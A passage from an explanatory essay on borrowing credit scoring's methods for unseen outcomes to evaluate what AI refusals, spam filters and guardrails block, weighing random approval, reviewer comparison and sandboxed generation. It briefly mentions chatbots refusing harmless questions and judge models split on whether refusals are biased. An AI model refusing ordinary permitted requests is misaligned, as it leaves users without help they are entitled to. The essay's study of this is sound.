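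|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting cases the system let through | Needed | Needed | Needed | No extra harm |
| Bounds | Needed | Not needed | Needed only to predict future cases | No extra harm |
| Outcomes from other records or a sandbox | Needed | Not needed | Needed | No extra harm if the sandbox is secure |
| Random approval | Needed | The lottery provides it | Needed | Needed |
| Comparing lenient and strict reviewers | Needed | Needed | Needed | No extra harm if reviewers already differ |

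Every remedy needs an outcome that people can agree on. Factual answers and deleted files usually have one, but bias doesn't. When Kashif and colleagues showed the same 63 refusals to several judge models, one flagged 98% as biased and another flagged 2%. Two lenders checking an account for payments 90 days late would rarely disagree. In appeals, the outcome is defined by the platform's own rules, so the bound can show that a platform broke those rules, but not that the rules were right.

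Overlap is often absent where mistakes would be most serious, because a well-run system refuses the most dangerous requests every time. Reweighting then fails, and so does comparing reviewers, unless some of them let such requests through. If human moderators receive posts at random, researchers could compare them the way they compare judges. A company that applies one model to everyone would first have to assign users at random to stricter and more lenient versions. Generating the refused answers privately doesn't require overlap, but the developer would have to keep dangerous answers secure.

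Chatbot users can adapt within seconds, much faster than loan applicants. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified how 16 models word their refusals. They suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether people change their behavior, distrust the model or rephrase the request, but they did not study people's reactions. If people do rephrase, the first refusal affects the requests that follow, which makes it performative. An operator that released some refused requests at random would also need to randomize once per person instead of once per request, or people who kept asking would make up too much of the sample.

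The most dangerous requests can't be approved at random because the harm could be too great, but that objection doesn't apply to posts that a spam filter has stopped or harmless questions that a chatbot tends to refuse. Results from those mild cases wouldn't show what would happen in the dangerous ones.

### How far the analogy holds

The analogy with lending holds best when people can judge what the system would have produced without knowing how anyone would use it. Examples include factual questions a model declines, posts that may be spam and file deletions that a guardrail blocks. Operators are better placed than lenders in these cases because they can recover the missing output, often within seconds instead of two years, and can record all the information the system used to make the decision. The main lesson from lending also applies unchanged, because testing only the cases a system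 lets through misled the bias audit much as it misled the lenders in Edinburgh and Spain.

Credit scoring's methods for handling unseen outcomes fail when the missing outcome is harm to people. Unlike a lender, a chatbot's operator has almost no recorded outcomes to reweight or extrapolate from. The harm may depend on what the user does months later, fall on someone who has never used the chatbot, or be too rare to measure. By the calculation used for random loans, estimating a rate of one in a million to within a fifth of its value would take about 96 million random approvals, and a single approval could do enough harm to outweigh the value of the estimate.

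A developer may be able to check only part of a refusal. It can find out whether the chatbot's hidden answer about household cleaners was accurate, but it can't tell from that answer whether sending it would have prevented an accident or helped someone cause one.
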